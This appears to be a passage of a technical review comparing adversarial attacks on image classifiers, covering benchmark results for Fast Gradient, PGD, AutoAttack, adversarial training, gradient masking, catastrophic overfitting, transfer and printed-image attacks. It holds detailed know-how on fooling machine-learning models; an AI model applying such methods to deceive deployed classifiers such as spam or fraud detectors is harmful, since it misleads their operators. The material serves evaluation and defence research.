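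*AttackBench* lists Fast Gradient among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10 under all three norms. The attack's average optimality was 37.9% under L2 and 28% under L1. For ImageNet, the benchmark left out some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10. It lists only the top five ImageNet attacks for each norm, and none of them is a single-step attack.

Fast Gradient, however, made only 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image, or 3% of the 2,000 calls allowed, while PGD made 1,990 calls. The 20 backward passes suggest that the search ran Fast Gradient 20 times instead of ten, computing the same gradient each time. Computing it once would reduce the total to about 22 calls.

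Leaving calls unused does not raise an attack's optimality score. An attack that makes 60 calls and one that makes 1,990 get the same score if they find equally small changes.

### One attack, several programs

Different libraries' versions of the same attack can give different results. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version scored about 26%. The Toolbox version starts from random points five times by default, instead of once, and used up its model calls before testing smaller perturbation budgets. Under L∞ on ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1%, while AdvLib's version, which uses a different loss function, scored 97%.

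Fast Gradient has little to configure, and under L∞ five libraries produced identical success rates and scores. But on the network trained to resist unseen attacks, one library took 1.1 seconds and the other four took between 16.9 and 18.4. This fifteenfold difference is larger than the difference in computation between one gradient step and ten, so switching libraries could reverse a ranking by failure rate.

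Some of the benchmark's scores also look wrong. On the undefended network, one library's APGD made a single forward pass and no backward passes, so it didn't attack any images. Its 5.2% success rate is the share of images that the network already misclassified. By the formula, its optimality should be zero, but the table lists it as 66%, which is higher than Fast Gradient's score. This error doesn't affect the broad comparison with PGD, where several libraries agree.

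### Four attacks on five networks

*Testing the limits* is a smaller comparison whose results are more favourable to Fast Gradient. It covers Fast Gradient, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on five networks, from a simple fully connected one to the deeper VGG11 and MobileNetV2. The data are MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The researchers ran each attack five times on each network and averaged the results.

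The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, in that order.

| Network | Fast Gradient | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 68 / 54 / 24 | 33 / 24 / 32 | 91 / 76 / 27 | 11 / 32 / 12 |
| LeNet | 11 / 43 / 29 | 1 / 25 / 37 | 93 / 72 / 27 | 6 / 28 / 18 |
| Simple convolutional | 84 / 64 / 43 | 86 / 45 / 43 | 72 / 83 / 44 | 86 / 78 / 45 |
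| MobileNetV2 | 8 / 65 / 3 | 3 / 75 / 11 | 96 / 54 / 11 | 17 / 75 / 5 |
| VGG11 | 4 / 60 / 31 | 15 / 74 / 38 | 93 / 78 / 31 | 2 / 13 / 15 |

Fast Gradient, a one-step attack, was never the most damaging of the four, but it beat PGD in six of the 15 cases, tied with it in one, and beat Carlini-Wagner in nine. Averaged over all 15, it reduced accuracy by 39 points, second to DeepFool at 63 and ahead of PGD at 36 and Carlini-Wagner at 30.

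The most likely explanation is that PGD and Carlini-Wagner had poor settings. With the same budget and a sensible step size, PGD should rarely do much worse than a single step. But on MNIST it lowered LeNet's accuracy by only one point, while Fast Gradient lowered it by 11. *Testing the limits* acknowledges that the researchers used fixed settings instead of tuning PGD's step size and the limits on Carlini-Wagner's optimiser for each network.

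Carlini-Wagner's weak results have a similar explanation. With enough computation, it searches until it finds a change that works, and it succeeded on every image in its inventors' tests. Here it lowered VGG11's accuracy on MNIST by only two points, so it usually stopped before finding such a change. The researchers ran their attacks with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. In *AttackBench*, that library's Carlini-Wagner attack fooled one adversarially trained network on 61% of images under L2, while AdvLib's version reached 99.9%.

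DeepFool leads partly because it has no fixed budget, and the researchers found its changes easier to see than those of the other attacks. On AttackBench, which penalises large changes, DeepFool's average L∞ score was lower than Fast Gradient's. Under L2, DeepFool did better than Fast Gradient on four of the five networks, but its average lead was small.

MobileNetV2 classified only 18% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before any attack, so no attack could lower its accuracy by more than 18 points. The figures for LeNet on MNIST are inconsistent, with a starting accuracy of 91% in one table and a 93-point drop under DeepFool in another. The study also reports no attack times, so readers cannot tell which attack caused the most errors per second.

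### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who want to know how robust a model is, and not which attack is best, usually run AutoAttack. This is a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- APGD with the usual classification loss, aiming for any error.
- APGD with a different loss, aiming for particular wrong classes.
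- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for a small change that reaches a chosen class.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and needs no gradients.

None of the four attacks is Fast Gradient. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail, so a weakness in one attack matters less. Their settings are fixed, which avoids the badly tuned PGD that can make a single-step attack look strong by comparison.

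RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to image classifiers. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, describes the aim as measuring robustness as accurately as possible "within a reasonable computational budget", so computation matters only as a limit on how thorough the test can be. The organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence, and record the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

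AutoAttack and RobustBench were still the usual standard in 2026. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely adopted framework of its kind, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as its standard tool. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted these robust models on the leaderboard:

| Data and norm | Budget | Robust models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 98 |
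| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 30 |

The newest CIFAR-10 models in that count date from 2024. *FastAT Benchmark* also criticises the leaderboard for mixing models with different designs, amounts of training and numbers of artificial training images. This makes it hard to tell whether a model ranks highly because of its training method. The problem affects comparisons between defences, but has little bearing on whether AutoAttack finds more errors than Fast Gradient.

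### Adding time to the cost

A ranking that ignores cost doesn't answer the question of an attacker in a hurry, or of a tester with little computing time. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, argue that real attackers have limited computing power, and that an attack that takes days is of little use in a real-time setting. They therefore count time as part of an attack's cost:

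cost = size of the change + θ · computing time

The weight θ sets the importance of time. At θ = 0, the formula gives the usual measure, which depends only on the size of the change.

Suppose one attack changes an image by 0.10 in 0.01 seconds, and another changes it by 0.08 in 0.10 seconds. If an attack's score is the size of its change plus θ times its runtime in seconds, and lower is better, the second attack has the better score at θ = 0, at 0.08. At θ = 2 the first scores 0.12 and the second scores 0.28. The first attack has the better score once θ exceeds about 0.22. These values depend on the units, since measuring time in milliseconds would give it a thousand times the weight at the same θ.

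Sheatsley and colleagues split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and built an attack from every combination. The parts were four loss functions, three ways of choosing which features to change, three norms, four optimisers and two optional steps. This gave 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They tested the attacks on seven datasets, including images, network traffic, malware and phishing websites, with values of θ from 0 to 2. As in AttackBench, they scored each attack by how far its accuracy curve lay from the best result that any of the attacks achieved.

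No single attack was best at every budget. On MNIST, counting time hardly changed the rankings under the L∞ norm, changed them gradually under L2, and changed them sharply when the budget limited the number of altered features. The rankings also depended on the type of model. In one MNIST comparison that ignored time, the ten best attacks against an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against an adversarially trained one.

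Fast Gradient steps along the sign of the gradient, which is meant for L∞ budgets. Even so, attacks that used only the sign beat attacks that used the gradient's actual values in half of the 42 relevant comparisons under an L2 budget.

Sheatsley and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 iterations and included no separate one-step attack, so the study does not show where Fast Gradient would rank. Most of the attacks had stopped improving within 100 iterations, so the differences in time came largely from how long each step took. Steps take longer in attacks that compute a separate gradient for every class. A one-step attack could still gain from counting time, even though the L∞ rankings were stable.

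How much speed matters to an attacker depends on the target. The longest time Carlini and Wagner observed, a few minutes per image, would be far too slow for someone altering network traffic as it passes.

A tester with little computing time can use Fast Gradient to show that a model is fragile, since each error it causes is a real error, but not that the model is robust, because an input may be unsafe even if the attack fails on it. As in the earlier example that combined one step with ten, the tester can also run Fast Gradient first and then use AutoAttack only on the images that are still classified correctly.

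Even with very little computing time, one step may not be the best choice. Fast Gradient made 60 calls per image in *AttackBench*, which are enough for three steps of PGD at each of ten values of ε. The benchmark reports results only with 2,000 calls allowed, so it doesn't show which attack would find smaller changes with 60. In the language-model tests by Ciosek and colleagues, two steps of PGD caused about as many errors per second as one sign step on one of the three models, so a few steps could be competitive here too.

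## Experiments on models trained to resist attack

Developers also use attacks to make models harder to fool. In adversarial training, they attack the training inputs and teach the model to classify the altered versions correctly. Each pass through the data requires a new attack on every input, so using an attack that needs only one gradient saves a lot of computation. But a network trained on Fast Gradient examples may become resistant to Fast Gradient attacks and remain easy to fool in other ways.

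### Training as a minimum of a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal of adversarial training as

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause, and finding it is the attacker's problem. The developer's problem is the outer minimum: choosing parameters that keep even this highest loss low.

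Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so developers run an attack and treat its result as the worst case. Each training update then lowers the loss at the attacked input. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth losses if the attack finds the worst case. If the attack finds a much weaker input, the update may not lower the loss at the worst-case input.

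Mądry and his co-authors used PGD as the training attack. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were very similar. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find inputs with much higher loss.

However, PGD makes training slow. With seven steps, each update needs eight gradients, seven for the attack and one for the parameters, while Fast Gradient needs two. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports almost the same fourfold difference in training time, with each pass through CIFAR-10 taking 105 seconds with PGD and 25 with a single step.

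### Gradient masking

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a network can reach a low loss on Fast Gradient examples without becoming robust. Instead, its loss can curve so sharply around each input that the gradient no longer points towards harmful changes. This is a form of gradient masking, and single-step training rewards it as much as it rewards real robustness.

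Suppose a two-class model has a single feature, the budget is 0.1, and changing the feature by δ gives a loss of

L(δ) = 0.5 + δ − 500δ³

With the logistic loss, the model makes an error once the loss exceeds about 0.69. The slope of the loss at the original input is +1, so Fast Gradient raises the feature by 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.1. Lowering it by 0.1 instead would have raised the loss to 0.9 and caused an error. A developer who trains on the Fast Gradient example sees only the loss of 0.1.

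PGD with small steps also fails if it starts from the original input, because it gets stuck near δ = 0.026, where the slope changes sign. An attack that first moves the feature by 0.05 in a random direction and then takes a gradient step of 0.05 works half the time, and still needs only one gradient. If the random move is to −0.05, the gradient step continues in the same direction and reaches the error at −0.1, but if it is to +0.05, the gradient step returns to the start.

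Tramèr and his co-authors tested this kind of attack on ImageNet networks. They limited the total change to each pixel to 16/256 of the brightness range, and the random step used half of that. Some of the networks had gone through adversarial training with a targeted Fast Gradient attack, which moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives error rates under the same targeted attack, with and without a random first step, and under a version with two gradient steps.

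| Network and training | No attack | One step | Random step, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Adversarially trained Inception v3 seemed almost fully resistant when tested only with the one-step attack. Adding a random step before the gradient step raised its error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. This combination also caused more errors than two gradient steps.

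The gradient's average length was 0.17 on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 0.10 on the ordinary one, so it had not simply vanished. But it pointed in a less useful direction, with the cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations falling from 0.13 to 0.02.

Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the training attacks on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained could not affect. This reduced the masking, but the resulting networks still had error rates similar to those of the earlier ones when an attacker with white-box access used several steps or a random first step.

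### Label leaking

The adversarially trained Inception v3 came from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They also trained and tested a network with ordinary FGSM, which uses the correct label. That network classified 76.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, but 88.7% of attacked ones when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. They called this higher accuracy under attack label leaking.

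Their explanation is that FGSM makes a simple, predictable change that depends on the correct label, so the network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used iterative attacks or attacks that did not use the correct label, which supports this explanation. They therefore advise against testing robustness with FGSM computed from the correct label, and suggest using the model's predicted label instead.

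*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) complicates this explanation because it reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the true label. It treats label leaking as a natural result of adversarial training. For some small budgets, the gradient at the attacked image pointed slightly against the gradient at the original. The one-feature example shows how such a reversal can help the classifier. The slope changes sign between the original input and the attacked one, so the attacked input ends up with a lower loss.

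Avoiding label leaking did not make the networks robust to iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network against single steps towards the least likely class. It classified 74.5% of images correctly under that attack at 8 pixel levels, but only 3.0% under the iterative version, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network.

### One step and PGD on the same networks

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each version with Fast Gradient and PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels.

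| Training | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under Fast Gradient | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On Fast Gradient examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A tester who used only Fast Gradient would choose the network trained on Fast Gradient examples, although PGD fooled it on every image. Choosing by training loss would lead to the same mistake, because each network's loss measured only the attack used in its training. The loss was about 0.006 for the network trained on Fast Gradient and 0.022 for the one trained on PGD.

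Fast Gradient also overestimated the robustness of the PGD-trained network, but only by about ten points. Training on a strong attack seems to leave the gradient reasonably informative. Mądry and his co-authors add that training on Fast Gradient examples can work when the allowed perturbations are smaller, because the loss is then often close enough to linear for one step to find nearly the same inputs as PGD.

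### Fast training with a random start

Wong and colleagues showed that single-step training can also work at 8 pixel levels if the attack starts from a random point:

δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇x L(x + η, y)))

Here η changes each feature by a random amount between −ε and ε, α is the step size, and clipping keeps the total change to each feature within ε. The tests of the trained networks used 50-step PGD with ten random restarts.

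| Training attack on CIFAR-10 | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

A result on MNIST makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation for the success of single-step training. Wong and his co-authors used an exact solver on small networks to check every possible change of up to 0.1. They proved that no such change could cause an error on 96.8% of digits after single-step training, and on 96.7% after PGD training.

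"Fast is better than free" is best known for training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, when earlier PGD training had taken days. Most of the saving came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which cut PGD training from 4,966 minutes with the original code to 17.5 minutes on the same hardware. Replacing PGD with a single gradient step cut the time further, to 6.3 minutes.

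### Catastrophic overfitting

The two complete failures in the table are examples of what Wong and his co-authors called catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes fairly robust at first, then loses nearly all its accuracy under PGD within a few passes through the data. They suggested checking for this with five-step PGD on a single batch of training images and stopping training when accuracy suddenly drops. For the network without a random start, stopping early kept accuracy under PGD at 38.9%, but benign accuracy was only 71.1%.

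In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under Fast Gradient rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under Fast Gradient.

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. A value of 1 means the gradient keeps the same direction, so one step works well. During the collapse, the measured alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

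Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same collapse in a very small network with a single layer of four filters. One filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed Wong and his co-authors' explanation that random starts help by exposing the network to more varied changes. They modified PGD so that every feature moved by exactly ε, which removed much of this variety, and training worked just as well (50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for unmodified PGD).

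Their explanation is that a random start makes the total change shorter. Part of the gradient step often cancels the random move, and clipping removes some of the rest. At 8/255, the total change has a typical L2 length about equal to that of a plain Fast Gradient step of 7/255. Training with this shorter step and no randomness gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% with a random start. A shorter change helps because the second-order term in the loss shrinks with the square of the change's length.

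This also explains why random starts only raise the budget at which training fails. With them, training worked up to 9/255 instead of 6/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Even two-step PGD training collapsed at large enough budgets.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255 but made training about three times slower than with plain Fast Gradient. In *FastAT Benchmark*, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10 and PGD training took 6,954, so GradAlign lost most of the time saved by using one step.

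### Causes and remedies since 2025

Researchers still disagree about the cause of catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the network almost completely forgetting features that several classes share, but this forgetting could as easily be a consequence of the collapse as a cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, where a model learns to respond to a particular trigger in the input. Here the trigger would be the pattern that the training attack adds.

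Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network's parameters every 100 batches during Fast Gradient training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while benign accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With a running average of the parameters, accuracy under PGD stayed at 44% to 46% throughout.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by about three-quarters. On this account, the parameters drift away from a robust solution and training doesn't correct the drift, because the loss hardly changes. This is a better explanation of why the collapse persists than of what starts it.

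*SORA* sorts most remedies into methods that add randomness, methods that add a penalty to the loss, and methods that adapt the step size. For example, one 2025 method sets each image's step size by how similar the random start is to the gradient direction.

Some of these methods now nearly match PGD training in much less training time. *FastAT Benchmark* trains the same network with each method. NuAT, a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for original and attacked images, reached 50.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack after 49 minutes of training. PGD training with averaged parameters reached 50.5% after 117 minutes.

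The ranking doesn't hold on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, where NuAT reached only 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD training. The benchmark also misses some collapses in robustness, because it scores the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD during training. Plain Fast Gradient training therefore gets 37.3% under AutoAttack, even if the network later loses all its robustness.

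Pan's remedy resets the parameters to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops by more than 8 points. It is added to a single-step method with two penalties, which collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the resets. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.5%.

Four runs are too few to show that the method is reliable, and Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%. The final accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold. In one run, resetting after a drop of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, but a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one pass later and led to 7.9%. The resets did not work for plain Fast Gradient training, where the average eventually drifted too.

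### Detecting a failed attack

An attack may cause few errors because the model is robust or for some other reason. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes automatic checks to tell these cases apart. One check warns if the program cannot compute the gradient or if every component of the gradient is zero. Another samples points near the input to test whether the loss is unstable there.

The zero-gradient check would not have caught the masking in the ImageNet networks, because their gradients were longer than normal. Sampling nearby points is more promising, since the loss curved sharply around the images. In the one-feature example, the gradient is 1 at the original input, so the problem can be found only by checking other points.

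Running a few more attack steps is not always enough to expose a model's weakness. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was causing errors on most inputs. Each of the three steps was 2/255, so together they could reach only three-quarters of the allowed perturbation.

Even a 50-step PGD attack can overestimate a model's robustness. In *FastAT Benchmark*, networks trained with a method called ELLE averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 32.5% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, which is roughly what two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give.

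Standard attacks can also miss weaknesses that adaptive attacks would find. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

### Errors per gradient on these networks

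The ImageNet results in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* let us check whether Fast Gradient's speed makes up for the errors it fails to cause. The table shows the net errors each attack added per 100 images, divided by the number of gradients as a rough stand-in for time.

| Network and training | One step | Random step, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 48 | 58 | 32 |
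| Inception v3, adversarial | 5 | 43 | 18 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 31 | 37 | 25 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 2 | 18 | 11 |

One step adds more errors per gradient than two steps on the ordinary networks, but on the adversarially trained networks two steps add about four times as many per gradient on Inception v3 and nearly seven times as many on Inception ResNet v2. Fixed overheads would widen this gap, because the two-step attack spreads them over more errors.

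Fast Gradient's speed cannot help an attacker when label leaking occurs, because the attack then causes fewer errors than leaving the images alone. The network that Mądry and his co-authors trained on Fast Gradient examples made 9.7 errors per 100 unaltered images and 4.9 per 100 images altered by Fast Gradient.

Networks trained on PGD examples are different, as the earlier break-even calculation showed. On Mądry and his co-authors' PGD-trained network, 20-step PGD computed twenty times as many gradients as Fast Gradient but added only about a third more errors. The claim about speed fails when training has made the gradient misleading, and adversarial training does not always do that.

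Meyers and colleagues left adversarially trained networks out of TRASHFIRE, so it could not have shown this reversal. Even on ordinary networks, plain Fast Gradient is not necessarily the best attack that uses a single gradient. In 2017, Tramèr and his co-authors found that taking a random step first raised the error rate on all five ImageNet networks they tested, including the three with ordinary training, and added almost no computation.

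## Evidence from models whose gradients the attacker cannot read

The timed benchmarks assume white-box access, so they count only the time an attack takes once the attacker has the model. An attacker may well have it if a product runs on a publicly downloadable model, but usually not if the target is a company's own spam filter or fraud detector. An attacker who lacks the model can estimate its gradient by sending it many inputs, or use the gradient of a substitute model. Both take extra time, which can change which attack causes errors fastest.

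### Estimating the gradient or using a substitute

An attacker who can see the model's scores can estimate one component of the gradient by changing one feature slightly and measuring the change in the loss:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h · eᵢ) − L(x)] / h

Here h is a small number, and eᵢ stands for a change of 1 to feature i alone. An input with n features requires n + 1 queries to the model, which is 785 for an MNIST digit and 268,204 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. If each query takes 50 milliseconds, Fast Gradient would need 39 seconds for the digit and 3.7 hours for the colour image.

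Practical attacks use far fewer queries, for example by randomly changing many features at once. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) that recent methods typically use fewer than 1,000. Taking only one step saves little time here, because using 1,000 queries to estimate one gradient takes as long as using 100 for each of ten rougher estimates.

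With a substitute, the attacker computes gradients on their own machine and sends each altered input to the victim once. The failure rate is then

errors per second = N · s / (F + N · (k · t + q))

where N is the number of inputs, s the share that fool the victim, F the time needed to obtain the substitute, k the number of steps, t the time per gradient, and q the time the victim takes to answer. White-box benchmarks set F to zero, and their q is one quick forward pass. A large F favours the attack with the higher success rate on the victim, as in the earlier network-traffic example, and so does a large q.

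### Early results on transfer

An attack transfers when images altered to fool one model also fool another. In the ImageNet study that described label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues also measured how often this happens. They used four networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random initializations, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images on each network, changing pixel values by up to 16 levels, and tested the altered images on the other three. The iterative attacks took 20 steps.

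The table gives averages. The transfer rate is the share of images that the victim misclassified, out of those that the attack made the source network misclassify. The last column covers all the images, including the roughly 22% that these networks misclassify without any attack.

| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate | Error rate on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Gradient | 66% | 54% | 51% |
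| Iterative | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 99.5% | 12% | 31% |

Fast Gradient was the strongest attack on the victims, although it was the weakest on the source network. It led the ordinary iterative attack by 15 points in transfer rate but by only about 5 points in total errors. The transfer rate matters more to an attacker who has many images and can discard those that fail on the source network. Total errors, shown in the last column, matter more to an attacker who has to use particular images.

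Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks were best when the attacker cannot read the victim's parameters. They suggested, but did not test, that iterative attacks overfit by exploiting details of the source network that other networks do not share. They also found that doubling the budget from 8 to 16 levels increased the number of images that transferred by more than 20%, but increased the number that fooled the source by less than 1%. A budget that is large enough in a white-box test can therefore be too small for transfer.

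### Momentum reverses the ranking

The advantage of a single step did not last long. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, kept the iterative attack but based each step on a running total of the gradients:

g ← μ · g + ∇x L / ‖∇x L‖₁

x ← x + α · sign(g)

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep, and α is the budget divided by the number of steps. The attack's success rate on other networks was highest when μ was about 1, which gives every past gradient equal weight.

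If the first gradient is (1, 3) and the second is (3, −1), dividing each by the sum of the absolute values of its components gives (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, −0.25). An ordinary iterative attack raises both features and then lowers the second one again. With momentum, the attack adds the two scaled gradients to get (1, 0.5), so its second step raises both features again. This makes the attack less likely to follow a peculiarity of one network.

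Dong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly, again changing each pixel by at most 16 levels. They computed attacks on four ordinary networks, one at a time. The adversarially trained target networks had been trained with Tramèr and colleagues' method, which uses attacks computed on several networks. The figures are average success rates.

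| Victim | One step | Ten ordinary steps | Ten steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source network itself | 65% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Other ordinary networks | 29% | 24% | 52% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 11% | 7% | 17% |

One step still transferred better than ten ordinary steps, as in the earlier study, but momentum nearly doubled its success rate on ordinary networks.

Attacking several source networks at once also helped. When Dong and colleagues averaged the class scores of three ordinary networks and tested the resulting images on a fourth, one step succeeded on 40% of images, ten ordinary steps on 58% and ten momentum steps on 79%. The iterative attack now did better than one step even without momentum, which fits the overfitting explanation, because a change that has to fool three networks cannot depend on the details of one.

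The result was less clear under an L2 budget. With six source networks, the one-step attack beat the ordinary iterative attack on four of the seven target models, including all three adversarially trained ones. The iterative attack with momentum beat both on all seven.

These success rates show how much the ranking by speed depends on the model being attacked. The next table applies the earlier formula to 1,000 images, using the average success rates on other ordinary networks and assuming each gradient takes 10 milliseconds to compute.

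| Situation | One step | Ten steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute ready, victim answers in 5 ms | 19 errors per second | 5 errors per second |
| Substitute ready, victim answers in 100 ms | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| One hour to obtain the substitute, victim answers in 100 ms | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Fast Gradient causes errors almost four times as fast as the momentum attack when the victim model responds as quickly as a model on the attacker's own machine. This advantage disappears if the victim's response takes about as long as ten gradient computations. With an hour of preparation, the momentum attack causes errors 1.8 times as fast as Fast Gradient, because both attacks then take nearly the same total time.

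### Later attacks and a common benchmark

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 transfer attacks and 29 query-based attacks in 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, under L2 and L∞ budgets.

Transfer attacks improved steadily over seven years relative to the ordinary iterative sign attack. The best untargeted one, SIA, applies several transformations to the image so that the gradient depends less on its exact pixels. When scores were averaged across several source networks, it reached a success rate of 78.5%. Some other leading methods retune the source network before the attack. Zheng and colleagues note that this adds computation, which would count against these methods in a ranking by errors per second.

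A single gradient step is now far from the best choice for transfer. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds an adaptive technique to momentum attacks and reports higher average success rates than the 2017 method on every model tested.

The most successful query attacks also used a substitute model. The attacker takes the substitute's gradient as a first guess and corrects it using the victim model's answers. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks of this kind that use the victim's scores had high success rates even with very small perturbation budgets. Transfer attacks that aim for changes meaningful to the network, rather than irregular noise, needed larger budgets to work well.

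Queries are a poor substitute for real gradients on difficult images. Zheng and colleagues tested attacks that receive only the predicted label, and counted an untargeted attack as failed after 10,000 queries. Some images reached or approached this limit under every method. These images tended to be far from class boundaries. On the same images, PGD with real gradients could succeed in relatively few iterations, while an attack with estimated gradients needed many more queries or failed.

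The number of queries per successful attack also varied by network design, with ConvNeXt and ViT generally requiring more than the older ResNet-50. But networks of all three designs were vulnerable to attacks computed on their own gradients, so a white-box benchmark could easily miss this difference.

### Printed and photographed images

An attacker who can read the gradient may still be unable to control what reaches the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) gave the attacker full access to an Inception v3 network but fed the network photographs of printed images. The attacks did not account for the printer or the camera.

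They altered ImageNet pictures with Fast Gradient and the same two iterative attacks as in their transfer study, using budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. They printed the original and altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, without carefully controlling the light, angle or distance. A program then used QR codes in the corners of the page to crop out each picture.

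Each test used 102 images, which were chosen at random in one set of tests. For the other set, Kurakin and colleagues selected images that the network classified correctly before the attack and got wrong afterwards with at least 80% confidence. The table gives the network's accuracy on images altered by 16 levels. Before printing, its accuracy on the altered versions of the selected images was zero by design.

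| Attack | Random images, before printing | Random images, photographed | Selected images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Gradient | 36.3% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| Iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. Kurakin and colleagues calculated a destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that no longer worked after the images were photographed. For randomly chosen images, it was 12.5% for Fast Gradient, 40.4% for the iterative attack and 72.2% for the attack aimed at the least likely class.

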